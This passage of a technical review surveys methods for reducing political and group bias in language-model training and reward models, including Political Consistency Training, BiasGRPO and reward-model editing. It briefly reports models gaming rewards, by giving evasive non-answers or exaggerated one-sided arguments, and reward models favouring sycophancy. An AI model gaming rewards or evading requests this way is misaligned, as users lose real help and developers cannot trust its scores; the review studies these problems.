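The method can correct an existing skew because each reward has more effect when the texts it favours are rare. If 90% of a model's articles are left-leaning and the leakage is again 0.2, the average selection weight under reward 1 is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. The left-leaning share therefore grows by a factor of only 1 / 0.92, or 1.09. Under reward 2, the average is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28, so the right-leaning share grows by a factor of 3.57. Using each reward half the time reduces the left-leaning share to 81% after one round, 71% after two and 57% after four.

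Averaging the two rewards into a single score would not do this. Articles on each side would gain from one reward what they lost from the other, so every article would have the same score and the share would stay at 90%.

How closely the mix follows $q$ depends heavily on leakage. If all the articles on a side have the same rewards and both leakages equal $\kappa$, the update can be solved exactly:

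$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \left(q - \frac{1}{2}\right)\frac{1+\kappa}{1-\kappa},$$

with values below 0 or above 1 meaning that one side disappears. The table gives the long-run left-leaning share. The reward gap is how much higher each scorer rates its own side.

| Reward gap | Leakage | $q = 0.5$ | $q = 0.52$ | $q = 0.6$ | $q = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.05 | 50% | 52% | 61% | 72% |
| 1.6 | 0.20 | 50% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
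| 0.7 | 0.50 | 50% | 56% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 50% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

Two strongly partisan scorers are therefore easier to balance than two mild ones. With a reward gap of 0.2, using the left-favouring scorer 60% of the time eventually removes every right-leaning article. Unequal leakage also shifts the result. If $\kappa_1$ is 0.2 and $\kappa_2$ is 0.05, using the scorers equally often gives a left-leaning share of 40%. The developer should measure the output each round and adjust $q$.

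### Assumptions about the two sides

The proof requires bounded rewards and two separate sets of high-scoring texts. Both sets must be present in the original model's output, because selection can't add a side that the model never writes. The proof also assumes that texts outside the two sets shrink in every round, which fits political writing poorly because many good articles are centrist.

Suppose centrist articles are rare, the two sides have equal shares, leakage is 0.2, and each scorer gives a centrist article half the selection weight it gives the articles it favours. The average selection weight is then about 0.6, so each round multiplies the centrist share by about 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83. After ten rounds, only about 16% of the original share would remain. Centrist articles would keep their share only if both scorers gave them a selection weight of at least 0.6. Falahati and colleagues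 add text that both rewards support to the analysis as a further set, and extend their results to any number of rewards. A developer who wants to keep centrist writing could add a third scorer that favours it.

Falahati and colleagues show that, when leakage vanishes, the final mix is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard way in economics to divide gains between parties. The mix maximises the product of the two sides' gains, raised to the powers $q$ and $1-q$. The size of each side's possible gain doesn't affect the mix, so a group that cares ten times as much gets no larger share. The "fair" division is set by $q$, which the proof doesn't specify and the developer has to choose.

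### Tests with several rewards

In simulations that apply the update exactly, the mix behaves as predicted. With $q = 0.4$, for example, one set of outputs ended with 39.7% to 39.9% of the total. The image experiments followed $q$ much less closely. Falahati and colleagues retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10 for 25 rounds, using two rewards that each favoured a different class of picture. They measured class entropy, which is higher when the images are spread more evenly across classes. The table's middle column gives the entropy of an exact split between two classes, using natural logarithms.

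| $q$ | Entropy of an exact split | Measured entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

At $q = 0.3$, the generator should have kept about 30% of its images in the less favoured class, but an entropy of 0.04 means that more than 99% belonged to a single class. Leakage above about 0.43 would cause such a collapse in the two-sided formula, and imperfect retraining might also cause it. A developer who wants a 70–30 mix therefore can't assume that setting $q$ to 0.7 will produce one.

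Using five equally likely class rewards instead of two raised entropy to 1.69 and improved image quality. Another experiment used three learned models of people's taste in images. When the developer left one out of the mixture, variety as measured by that model fell to roughly the level seen with a single reward. For political data, this suggests that alternating between a left-leaning and a right-leaning scorer would do little to protect a regional party or a religious minority whose views neither scorer represents.

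The language experiments are closer to a developer's needs but don't involve politics or demographic groups. In one, a small GPT-2-style model kept a wider range of text lengths when its two rewards favoured very different lengths. In the other, Falahati and colleagues retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B for 30 rounds on 500 new responses per round, using a helpfulness reward, a safety reward, or each reward half the time. Training on one reward alone improved either helpfulness or safety and harmed the other, while alternating kept both competitive. About 60% of the two-word sequences in the alternating model's output were distinct, compared with 47–49% for the single-reward models.

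Helpfulness and safety are easier to combine than opposing political views because one response can be both helpful and safe. The Qwen model could score well with both scorers by giving the same kind of answer. A model trained with one left-favouring scorer and one right-favouring scorer would more likely learn to write two kinds of article, and a user who asked one question would still get only one kind.

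## Training on matched prompts with rewards for equal treatment

Developers can use paired prompts, such as requests for essays on gun control and gun rights, to train a model as well as test it. They can write training prompts in mirrored pairs, or copy an example and change only the group it names. Unequal treatment then appears as a difference between the model's two responses, and developers can train the model to remove it.

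### Swapping the group in existing text

Counterfactual data augmentation means training on both a text and its swapped copy, as with the nurses' biographies. The simplest form, which *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes, swaps 124 pairs of gendered words, so "the woman cleaned the kitchen" is paired with "the man cleaned the kitchen." *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) tested a more grammatical version on a program that identifies which words refer to the same person. The program's bias score fell by 66%, and its accuracy rose slightly.

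Swaps can also produce odd or false text. Without extra rules, they turn Queen Elizabeth into a king and change "her" to "his" where it should be "him". *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a man who has hot flashes because of menopause. In a check of 500 swapped sentences, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) found 22 errors (4.4%), mostly mismatched names and pronouns.

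Even correct swaps add little variety. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), swapping reduced a classifier's gap between men and women from 7.2 points to 0.7 but hurt its accuracy, because the new examples were near-duplicates. New examples written by a language model left a gap of 1.9 points but gave the best accuracy. A language model can also make the swaps. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), the model picks the most natural replacement from a list. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026), the model rewrites the whole sentence and a filter removes ambiguous results.

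Swapping terms is much harder in political text. Replacing "Obama" with "Reagan" in a sentence about the Affordable Care Act makes the sentence false, and few political terms have an exact opposite. A developer can avoid these problems by mirroring only the prompts and scoring the answers the model writes.

### Scoring answers with reinforcement learning

*Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt that rewarded GPT-2 for wording that a classifier could not place on the left or right. It used prompts that differed only in a person's name, a US state or a topic. Its measure of how much the text's political lean depended on these details fell from 1.31 to 0.34. But that measure came from a second classifier trained on the same news articles as the first, and the average bias rating from 170 human raters fell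 only from 4.72 to 4.25 on a seven-point scale.

Recent work on both political and group bias uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and a scorer gives each one a reward $r_i$. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

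Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The model then writes a new group for the next prompt. GRPO also uses the lower-scored responses, which fine-tuning on the top-scored candidate discards. It compares each response's reward only with the others in its group, so the overall level of the rewards doesn't matter. If all the responses earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

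### Political Consistency Training

Phan and colleagues use GRPO in Political Consistency Training, which aims to make a model give politically balanced answers to open questions and be equally helpful whichever side it is asked to argue for.

The topics come from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which has roughly 1,000 entries. A language model kept about 500 that divide left and right in US or Western politics, and summarised each side's position. For the first aim, each topic became an open prompt, "Tell me about" followed by its name. For the second, a language model wrote four requests per topic, asking how good the left's position is, how bad it is, and the same two questions about the right's. The final training set has 500 prompts for each aim, so it leaves out most of the roughly 2,000 requests written for the second, and some of those it includes may be missing the matching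 request about the other side.

Each open prompt comes with two anchors, sample answers that mark the ends of a political scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them while playing a secret activist, once for the left and once for the right, under instructions to seem neutral and make no false claims. Phan and colleagues had tried four models for this job. The two anchors differed enough to be useful in 97.6% of Gemini's pairs, slightly below the figures for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. The figure for GPT-5.5 was only 44.6%, because its left and right versions were often hard to tell apart.

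Gemini also acts as both judges during training. The sentiment judge places each answer to an open prompt on a scale from 1 (as slanted as the left anchor) to 5 (as slanted as the right anchor), with 3 as the midpoint. It also rates the answer's substance from 0 to 2. The reward is the product of two numbers based on these ratings:

| Political slant | Broken or merely descriptive (0) | Evasive conclusion (1) | Substantive, with a real conclusion (3) |
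|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (4) | 0 | 4 | **12** |
| Somewhat slanted (2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strongly slanted (1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying the balance score by the helpfulness score gives a balanced, helpful answer a reward of 4 × 3 = 12. A balanced but evasive answer gets 4 × 1 = 4, and a strongly slanted but helpful one gets 1 × 3 = 3. A balanced but broken answer gets 4 × 0 = 0, whereas adding the scores would give it 4 + 0 = 4, the same as a strongly slanted but helpful answer (1 + 3 = 4).

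Suppose the model writes four answers with rewards of 12, 6, 4 and 3. Their mean is 6.25 and their standard deviation is 3.49, so the advantages are 1.65, −0.07, −0.64 and −0.93, and only the first answer, which is balanced and helpful, becomes more probable. An untrained model may not write such an answer at all. If the rewards are 6, 4, 3 and 3, the best answer is still somewhat slanted, but it has an advantage of 1.63 and is reinforced almost as strongly, so the model can move toward balance in steps.

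The helpfulness judge scores answers to the one-sided requests from 0 to 5, and these scores become rewards of −4, −2, −1, −0.5, 1 and 2. The largest increase is from 0 to 1, for avoiding gibberish, and the second largest is from 3 to 4, for giving specific evidence. A score of 5 also requires a measured tone and some engagement with opposing views, so an answer in extreme language can't score above 4, even if its evidence is good.

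### Why each aim needs the other

A model could game either reward used alone, just as it could game either consistency score. Phan and colleagues warn that training only for balance could produce answers with no concrete claims, and that training only for helpfulness could produce exaggerated arguments for every side.

The helpfulness judge's cap on extreme language is a weak safeguard because an exaggerated answer can still earn a reward of 1 out of 2. Phan and colleagues therefore mix both kinds of prompt in a single training run.

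The substance rating favors answers that reach a conclusion, a choice some developers would reject. An answer about abortion must reach a real conclusion to earn 12, while a careful summary that leaves the verdict to the reader can earn at most 4. The judge's instructions allow a qualified, many-sided verdict, but a developer who doesn't want a model to give opinions would need to change this part of the reward.

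### Results for Qwen3-14B

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model. On their test of 50 paired subjects, Sentiment Consistency (how similarly the model frames the two subjects) rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final scores were higher than any frontier model's in the comparison. With three other judge models, the trained model's Sentiment Consistency ranged from 45.2% to 59.8%, more than twice the original model's.

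These are large gains, but slant remains. A score of 61.5% is still closer to "slight bias" (50%) than to "no bias" (100%).

The test also resembles the training data. One of its five prompt templates, "Tell me how good X is", has the same form as the helpfulness prompts, and Helpfulness Consistency rose most on that template, from 33.4% to 95.0%. The score also rose from 57.2% to 96.1% on prompts beginning "Argue that", so the model learned more than one phrasing. But the test's subjects, such as gun control, are the kind of topic on Wikipedia's list, so the tests with other material are better evidence.

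The model's score on Anthropic's even-handedness test, whose prompts are worded quite differently, rose from 82% to 98%. Refusals fell from 4% to zero. The model offered opposing views slightly more often (43% of the time, up from 39%), so it didn't improve by dropping them.

The model's policy preferences also moved toward the centre, although the training did not directly reward centrist policy choices. On a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5, the model went from −8.1 to −5.0, so it still leans left. The scale is only approximate because the politicians' positions come from a language model's simulation of their preferences.

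Another test measures how the model values people's lives by making it choose between outcomes that affect different numbers of people from different groups. The test estimates an exchange rate $r_i$ for each group, which is the number of its members the model values as much as one member of a reference group. The distance from equal valuation is the average of $|\log_{10} r_i|$. A distance of 0 means equal value, and 1 means valuations typically differ by a factor of 10.

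| Category | Reference | Distance before | Distance after | Typical factor before | Typical factor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | White people | 1.58 | 0.52 | 38 | 3.3 |
| Political orientation | Moderates | 1.45 | 0.68 | 28 | 4.8 |
| Religion | Atheists | 0.42 | 0.29 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Public figures | The model itself | 1.55 | 1.18 | 35 | 15 |

Before training, the model valued all four non-white groups far below white people. It valued those four almost equally to each other, since Phan and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.63, which is what one value at 0 and four at 1.58 would give. Training greatly reduced the gap even though the training prompts had nothing to do with trading off lives, which is good evidence of a broader effect. But the valuations still typically differed by a factor of 3.3, which is far from equal.

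All of these results come from single exchanges with one 14-billion-parameter model. Phan and colleagues note that a user who reveals a political opinion early in a conversation may get less help many turns later, which their test would miss.

### When paired topics are not parallel

Phan and colleagues chose their 50 test pairs by hand, and some match even less well than Obama and Reagan. For example, they pair systemic racism with rugged individualism and use templates to ask the model to argue that each is good. Systemic racism is an alleged injustice and rugged individualism is an ideal, so a sensible model might well add more caveats to the first essay and lose points for it. Other pairs, such as empathy and logic or Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel, are only loosely related to politics.

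Poorly matched pairs can't explain most of the improvement, because each one makes up only 2% of the test. They matter more to a developer who wants a perfect score, because the model might have to treat different things as if they were the same to get one. Before using such a test, the developer could ask people from both parties which pairs they consider fair and drop the rest.

This objection applies less to the training, because no reward depends on comparing answers about different subjects. The sentiment judge compares each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning account of the same topic, and the helpfulness judge evaluates one answer at a time.

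But the mirrored requests can still be worded unequally. The instructions for writing them include the examples "how bad open border policies are for American workers" and "how bad climate change denial is for the planet". Few supporters of immigration would call their position "open borders", and few opponents of climate regulation would call theirs "denial". A model that answers both requests helpfully accepts one loaded description from each side. This is balanced only if such descriptions are equally common on both sides of the full set.

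Lopsided anchors can cause a similar problem. If the right anchor is strongly slanted and the left one only mildly, the midpoint between them leans right, and the model learns to treat that midpoint as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They checked whether the two anchors differed clearly and whether either one argued for the wrong side, but a lopsided pair could pass both checks. They suggest using anchors that people write and label, but have not yet tried this.

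A midpoint can also be wrong when the evidence favours one side. Banning false claims in the anchors helps, because two accurate accounts should agree on the facts and differ only in emphasis. But the ban depends on Gemini following the instruction, and an accurate account can still mislead by leaving things out.

### BiasGRPO

Reddy and colleagues' method, BiasGRPO, applies GRPO to stereotypes and hostility toward groups. They started with an earlier preference set of 1,145 questions about race, gender and religion, each with a favourable and an unfavourable answer. Three language models then wrote 8,855 new entries, which extended the set to 11 areas, including age, disability and nationality. They also added 10,000 social media comments and 999 questions that don't give enough information for an answer, for a total of 20,999 prompts.

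The synthetic text had a Vendi Score of 126.7, about 73% of the human comments' score of 174.1. The comparison is rough because the comments were 11-token fragments and the synthetic sample mixed questions with answers.

The reward comes from a very small model that scores a text from 0 (most biased) to 1 (least biased). To train it, Reddy and colleagues had language models pick the most and least biased sentences from sets of four. They argue that relative judgments suit this task because a perfectly unbiased answer is hard to define. GRPO also compares answers with each other, so the least biased answer in a group gets a positive advantage even if all of them are biased.

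They compared GRPO with a variant of DPO, trained on the favourable and unfavourable answers, and with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is an older reinforcement learning method that trains a second model to predict the expected reward, and this prediction can be unreliable. They applied all three methods to Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters.

| Test | Original | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
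|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity in text about groups (BOLD) | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| Toxicity after risky prompts (RealToxicityPrompts) | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Correct on ambiguous BBQ questions | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Correct on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

GRPO reduced toxicity most, but the BBQ result is weak. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%, more than any of the trained models. Increasing the group size from four responses per prompt to eight raised the BBQ score to 37.8%, while groups of two scored only 27.8%. Groups of eight also give the scorer twice as many responses to rate, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), GRPO again reduced toxicity,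 but the BBQ score fell from 48.7% to 47.2%. DPO and PPO also lowered the BBQ score slightly.

BiasGRPO doesn't reward helpfulness, so a model can score well by avoiding the request. When a prompt required the trained model to fill a blank with "he" or "she" in a sentence about an activist, it wrote "the activist" instead. Reddy and colleagues consider this desirable because the prompt forced a choice of gender. They cite the steady TruthfulQA score as a sign that the model still understood its prompts. But TruthfulQA tests factual questions, so it can't show whether the model has become more evasive on sensitive subjects. The substance rating in Political Consistency Training is meant to prevent such evasion.

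### Comparing the two sides directly

BiasGRPO scores each response separately, so it can miss unequal treatment, as OpenAI's single-response test of political bias can. A woman and a man might both receive polite advice about asking for a raise, but the man's advice could be more ambitious. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that ordinary GRPO can't correct this. If three answers to the woman earn rewards of 4, 5 and 6, and three to the man earn 5, 6 and 7, GRPO subtracts each set's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Both sets then have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, which removes the one-point gap. In their experiments, standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups.

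Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. A question about menopause can therefore keep its different answers. For the other pairs, they add a penalty on the gap between the average rewards $\mu$ and $\mu'$ of the two prompts:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2.$$

This changes each response's reward by roughly $\alpha$ times the gap times the response's distance from its own group's mean, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the reward for the best answer to the man drops from 1.22 to 0.72, and the reward for the best answer to the woman rises from 1.22 to 1.72. The model still improves on both prompts but learns faster from the woman's. If $\alpha$ were above 1.22, the man's best answer would have a negative reward, and the model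 would close the gap partly by giving him worse advice.

The average rewards may not be comparable, however, because a reward model learns only which of two answers to the same prompt is better. It could give every answer to the man an extra point without making more mistakes in training. Demir and colleagues solve this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. They use fixed rules to change words such as "he" to "she" in the answers to the man, then score those answers as if the woman had asked. Any remaining gap must come from the answers or from errors in the swap. They report that their methods reduced the differences between groups, kept overall quality, and still let the model adapt its answers when race or gender was relevant.

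This solution is hard to apply to politics because swapping words doesn't turn a good essay for gun control into a good essay for gun rights. A developer could penalise the gap in average helpfulness scores between the two kinds of essay, but would first have to show that the judge applies the same standard to both.

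## Political and group bias in the models that score the data

A judge model that scores essays for gun control slightly higher than equally good essays for gun rights will tilt any dataset a developer selects with it. In the extreme case, the judge scores every left-leaning text above every right-leaning one. If the candidate texts are evenly split, keeping the best of every four then yields a dataset that is 94% left-leaning after one round, because only $0.5^4$, or about 6%, of the groups of four contain no left-leaning text.

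Few scorers are so partisan. A more realistic assumption is that each side's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, with the left's centered slightly higher. The table shows the left-leaning share after one round, starting from an even split.

| Gap between the two averages | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 55% | 59% |
| 0.4 standard deviations | 60% | 67% |
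| 1 standard deviation | 74% | 86% |
| Scorer always prefers the left | 94% | Over 99.9% |

A developer can estimate a scoring model's political gap by scoring matched left-leaning and right-leaning texts, subtracting one average from the other and dividing by the standard deviation. A gap of 0.4 in favor of left-leaning texts is easy to miss in individual scores, because a random right-leaning text still scores higher than a random left-leaning one 39% of the time. Developers select from larger pools to get better texts, but this also increases the skew.

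### Left lean after training on facts

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They used three open reward models of the time to score 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair contained a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on the same topic. All three reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the largest model had the widest gap.

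That lean could have come from the politics of the people who supplied the preference data. To remove this influence, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: questions that invite common misconceptions, claims about Wikipedia subjects, science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. They deleted the few political examples, about 2% of the first dataset and less than 1% of the others. They trained three sizes of the open model Pythia on each dataset, and 11 of the 12 resulting models favoured the left-leaning statements.

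The results by topic count against the explanation that the facts themselves favour the left. The table shows how much higher the right-leaning statements scored than the left-leaning ones, calculated by adding the overall and topic effects from the study's regressions. The two columns use different scales, so figures can only be compared within a column.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
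|---|---|---|
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |

The truth-trained models' left lean doesn't seem to come from facts. If it did, it should have been strongest on climate change, where scientific evidence settles much of the dispute, but their gap on labour unions, a subject that depends more on values, was over three times as large. It's also hard to see how science questions would teach a model to favour the death penalty.

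Accidental features of the data could also explain the lean. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both contained "not" more often, a model could learn to give lower scores to statements with that word. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the reward models' pattern for the machine-written facts, so style may well explain the lean there. It didn't reproduce the pattern for the other three datasets, but such a classifier would miss subtler features, such as tone.

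The test statements may not be evenly matched either. One pair contrasts support for equal rights for LGBTQ+ people with a claim that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. A scorer that rewards gentle wording would rate the first statement higher regardless of politics.

The biggest gap in the experiment is the lack of a control in which the same models were trained on shuffled true and false labels. That would have shown how much of the lean was there already. All 12 truth-trained models started from Pythia, and Ceron and colleagues found about 2.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Pythia's pre-training corpus. Without the control, the result is weak evidence that training for truth causes a left lean, but better evidence that a scorer can lean even after a developer removes political examples from its training data.

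### Whose survey answers the scores resemble

A later study seems to point the other way. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models in 2024 and found that their scores best matched the opinions of people in the American South with less formal education.

The test used 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into shares, with each answer's share proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is its score. The alignment between a model and a group on a question with $N$ ordered answers is

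$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c=1}^{N-1}\left|F_{\text{model}}(c) - F_{\text{group}}(c)\right|,$$

where $F(c)$ is the combined share of the first $c$ answers. A value of 1 means that the two distributions are identical.

An invented question about raising the minimum wage shows how a model can lean left and still match a group that doesn't:

| | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | Alignment with the model |
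|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 30% | 27% | 23% | 20% | – |
| Group A | 70% | 20% | 7% | 3% | 0.70 |
| Group B | 22% | 26% | 27% | 25% | 0.93 |

The reward model favours supporting the policy by 57% to 43%, while group B narrowly opposes it. The model still matches group B much better than the enthusiastic supporters in group A, because its scores barely distinguish between the four answers. Any group with widely spread opinions would look close to such a model.

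Elle's wider results fit this explanation. The models matched people who chose "Other" as their party relatively well, and people with more extreme ideologies poorly. A simple check would be to replace the reward model with one that gives every answer the same share. If less educated Southerners were still the best-matched group, the finding would be weak evidence about the models' values.

Several other differences help reconcile the two studies. Pew's questions cover subjects such as science and personal relationships, where many answers have no clear political side. Less educated Southerners are also a politically mixed group, so a model can resemble them without leaning right. The choice of models probably matters less, because both studies included UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter model. The seven models' rankings of education groups were also much less consistent with one another (an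 average rank correlation of 0.42) than their rankings of income groups (0.91), so the education finding is one of the less stable ones.

The paired statements are the more relevant test for a developer choosing between candidate texts, because selection depends on which text scores higher. The survey comparison suits a developer who wants to match the views of a population.

Elle also tried to change which opinions the reward models favored by describing a person in the prompt or telling the model to answer as a member of a group. The effects were very small, so a developer can't rely on prompts to correct a reward model's bias. A good result on one bias test also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. For example, UltraRM did well on BBQ but preferred stereotyped sentences for every group in StereoSet.

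### Values from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model on preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied what remains of the original model after this training. They used ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, to score one-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

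The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. The 60–40 result in the first table doesn't apply directly, because selection compares whole texts rather than single words, but a gap of that size is large enough to matter for selection.

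To find the source, Christian and colleagues compared the underlying language models. If Gemma gives a word probability $p$ and Llama gives it probability $q$, their measure is

$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p).$$

The logarithms show which model favours the word, and the average probability keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the list. A word with $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.6$ scores 0.35 × 1.79, or 0.63. For one pair of models, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token (0.50) and "Love" nearly the lowest (−0.39). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models. The pre-trained versions tested already showed the same split between achievement and relationships.

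Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical preference data. The gap between the models built on Llama and those built on Gemma narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking before it closed. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both after that much training.

This work offers a plausible source for the political lean in the truth-trained Pythia models, although it doesn't measure political lean, and a preference for "freedom" could be left- or right-leaning. Its results also mean that two scorers with the same base model may share a bias even if different companies trained them, so their agreement is weak evidence that a text is balanced.

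### Gender stereotypes in preference labels

Biased labels can also introduce a bias that the base model didn't have. *From Constitutions to Control* tested this by deliberately corrupting preferences about job advice. Each prompt described a person and asked which of two jobs suited them better. Women made up at least 90% of workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. Each description appeared in two versions that differed only in whether the name and pronouns were female or male.

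The researchers used the language model they planned to train as the judge, and it chose the better recommendation under Anthropic's constitution. Its choices matched gender stereotypes 52% to 58% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then reversed each non-stereotyped choice with probability $q$. If 55% of the original choices matched stereotypes, setting $q = 0.4$ raised that share to 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.4, or 73%, and $q = 1$ made every label stereotyped.

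The researchers trained five ordinary reward models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 400 of these labels. They also refitted the 89-item rubric reward. They then used each reward to select recommendations for 1,000 new descriptions, again with both names. Finally, they fine-tuned Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS on the selected recommendations and tested them on 200 further job cases.

They also tested the models on 100 pairs of films, each with one film that men had rated relatively highly and one that women had. The models had to recommend one film from each pair to a friend with a male or female name. A model that ignored the name would match the stereotype half the time.

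With ordinary reward models, the share of stereotyped job recommendations rose substantially as the researchers corrupted more labels. Film recommendations also became more stereotyped, although the biased data contained no films. With the rubric reward, both shares changed little. The pattern was similar for all three language models.

The rubric resisted the bias because of how it scores discrimination. A grader compares the recommendation with a fresh answer to the same description without the name and pronouns. The score, from 0 to 4, shows how far the advice changed but not whom the change favoured. In this invented example, the model recommends the electrician's job when it doesn't know the person's gender:

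| Name | Recommendation | Fits the stereotype? | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley | Dental hygienist | Yes | 3 |
| Ashley | Electrician | No | 0 |
| Michael | Dental hygienist | No | 3 |
| Michael | Electrician | Yes | 0 |

A positive weight on the score would select the stereotyped job for Ashley but the unstereotyped one for Michael. A negative weight would select the electrician's job for both, so no single weight can favour the stereotype in both cases. An ordinary reward model takes the name and the job together as input, so it can learn the combination directly.

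The stereotype could still enter through the other 88 items, but only if an item scored the same job differently depending on who received it. An item that favoured hygienists for everyone wouldn't have this effect, because it would make Ashley's advice more stereotyped and Michael's less so. But a grader with stereotypes might, for example, rate the hygienist's job as more attentive to Ashley's situation than to Michael's. The biased labels would then increase the weight on attentiveness, and the stereotype would return through an item that seems neutral.

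The comparison also favored the rubric. The researchers fitted it to 200 biased job rankings and about 600 unaltered rankings from other tasks, but they trained the ordinary reward models further on biased labels alone. Some of the rubric's stability may come from the unaltered rankings. Training an ordinary reward model on the same mix of rankings would show how much. The version of the rubric with restricted weights gave similar results, which suggests that the choice of items mattered more than the restriction.

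The same protection wouldn't extend to political lean. Labels that favour one side could raise the weight on the item for that side's argument, although the developer could see the change and reverse it. The researchers corrected sycophancy in this way by adding a penalty, after which the trained models' ratings of a poem or an argument depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

### Editing a trained reward model

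A developer who already has a biased reward model may be able to correct it without retraining. A typical reward model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers $h$, then computes the reward as $w^{\mathsf T}h + b$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits $w$ and leaves $h$ unchanged.

First, they train a small network to recognise attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy in $h$. To learn length, for example, the network uses differences in word count and pairs of responses that someone has deliberately lengthened or shortened. They then find the direction $C$ in which $h$ tends to move as the attribute increases, and subtract part of that direction from the weights:

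$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^{\mathsf T}C}{C^{\mathsf T}C}\,C.$$

Suppose $h$ has only two numbers, with $w = (3, 1)$ and $C = (1, 1)$. The fraction is 4 / 2 = 2, so a full edit ($\lambda = 1$) gives $w' = (1, -1)$. Adding $C$ to $h$ raised the reward by 4 points before the edit and doesn't change it afterward. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 gives $w' = (2, 0)$, and adding $C$ then raises the reward by 2 points.

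For each new dataset, the method picks the attributes to correct by checking how strongly the scores vary with each one and how much each edit would change the scores. It needs the responses and their scores but no preference labels. The table shows how often the five reward models, on average, scored the better response higher.

| Test | Original | Stronger retraining method | BiasReducer, several edits |
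|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

These gains are large for such a small change, but guessing would score 50%. On Arena-StyleConflict, where style conflicts with people's actual preferences, the edits took the scorer from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing.

The edits also improved models trained with the reward. Qwen3-4B averaged 331 words per answer after training with one original reward model and 285 after training with the edited version. An independent judge found less sycophancy and slightly higher quality.

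Liu and colleagues corrected style and sycophancy, not political lean or group bias. A developer could try to extend the method by rewriting the same news reports with different slants and using the resulting pairs to find a left–right direction. However, the method limits the size of each edit by choosing $\lambda$ so that accuracy on held-out preference pairs doesn't fall too far. If the people who labelled those preference pairs favoured left-leaning answers, removing the lean would lower measured accuracy, and the limit would preserve the bias. The developer would need politically balanced preference pairs to choose $\lambda$.

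### Fairness constraints during reward training

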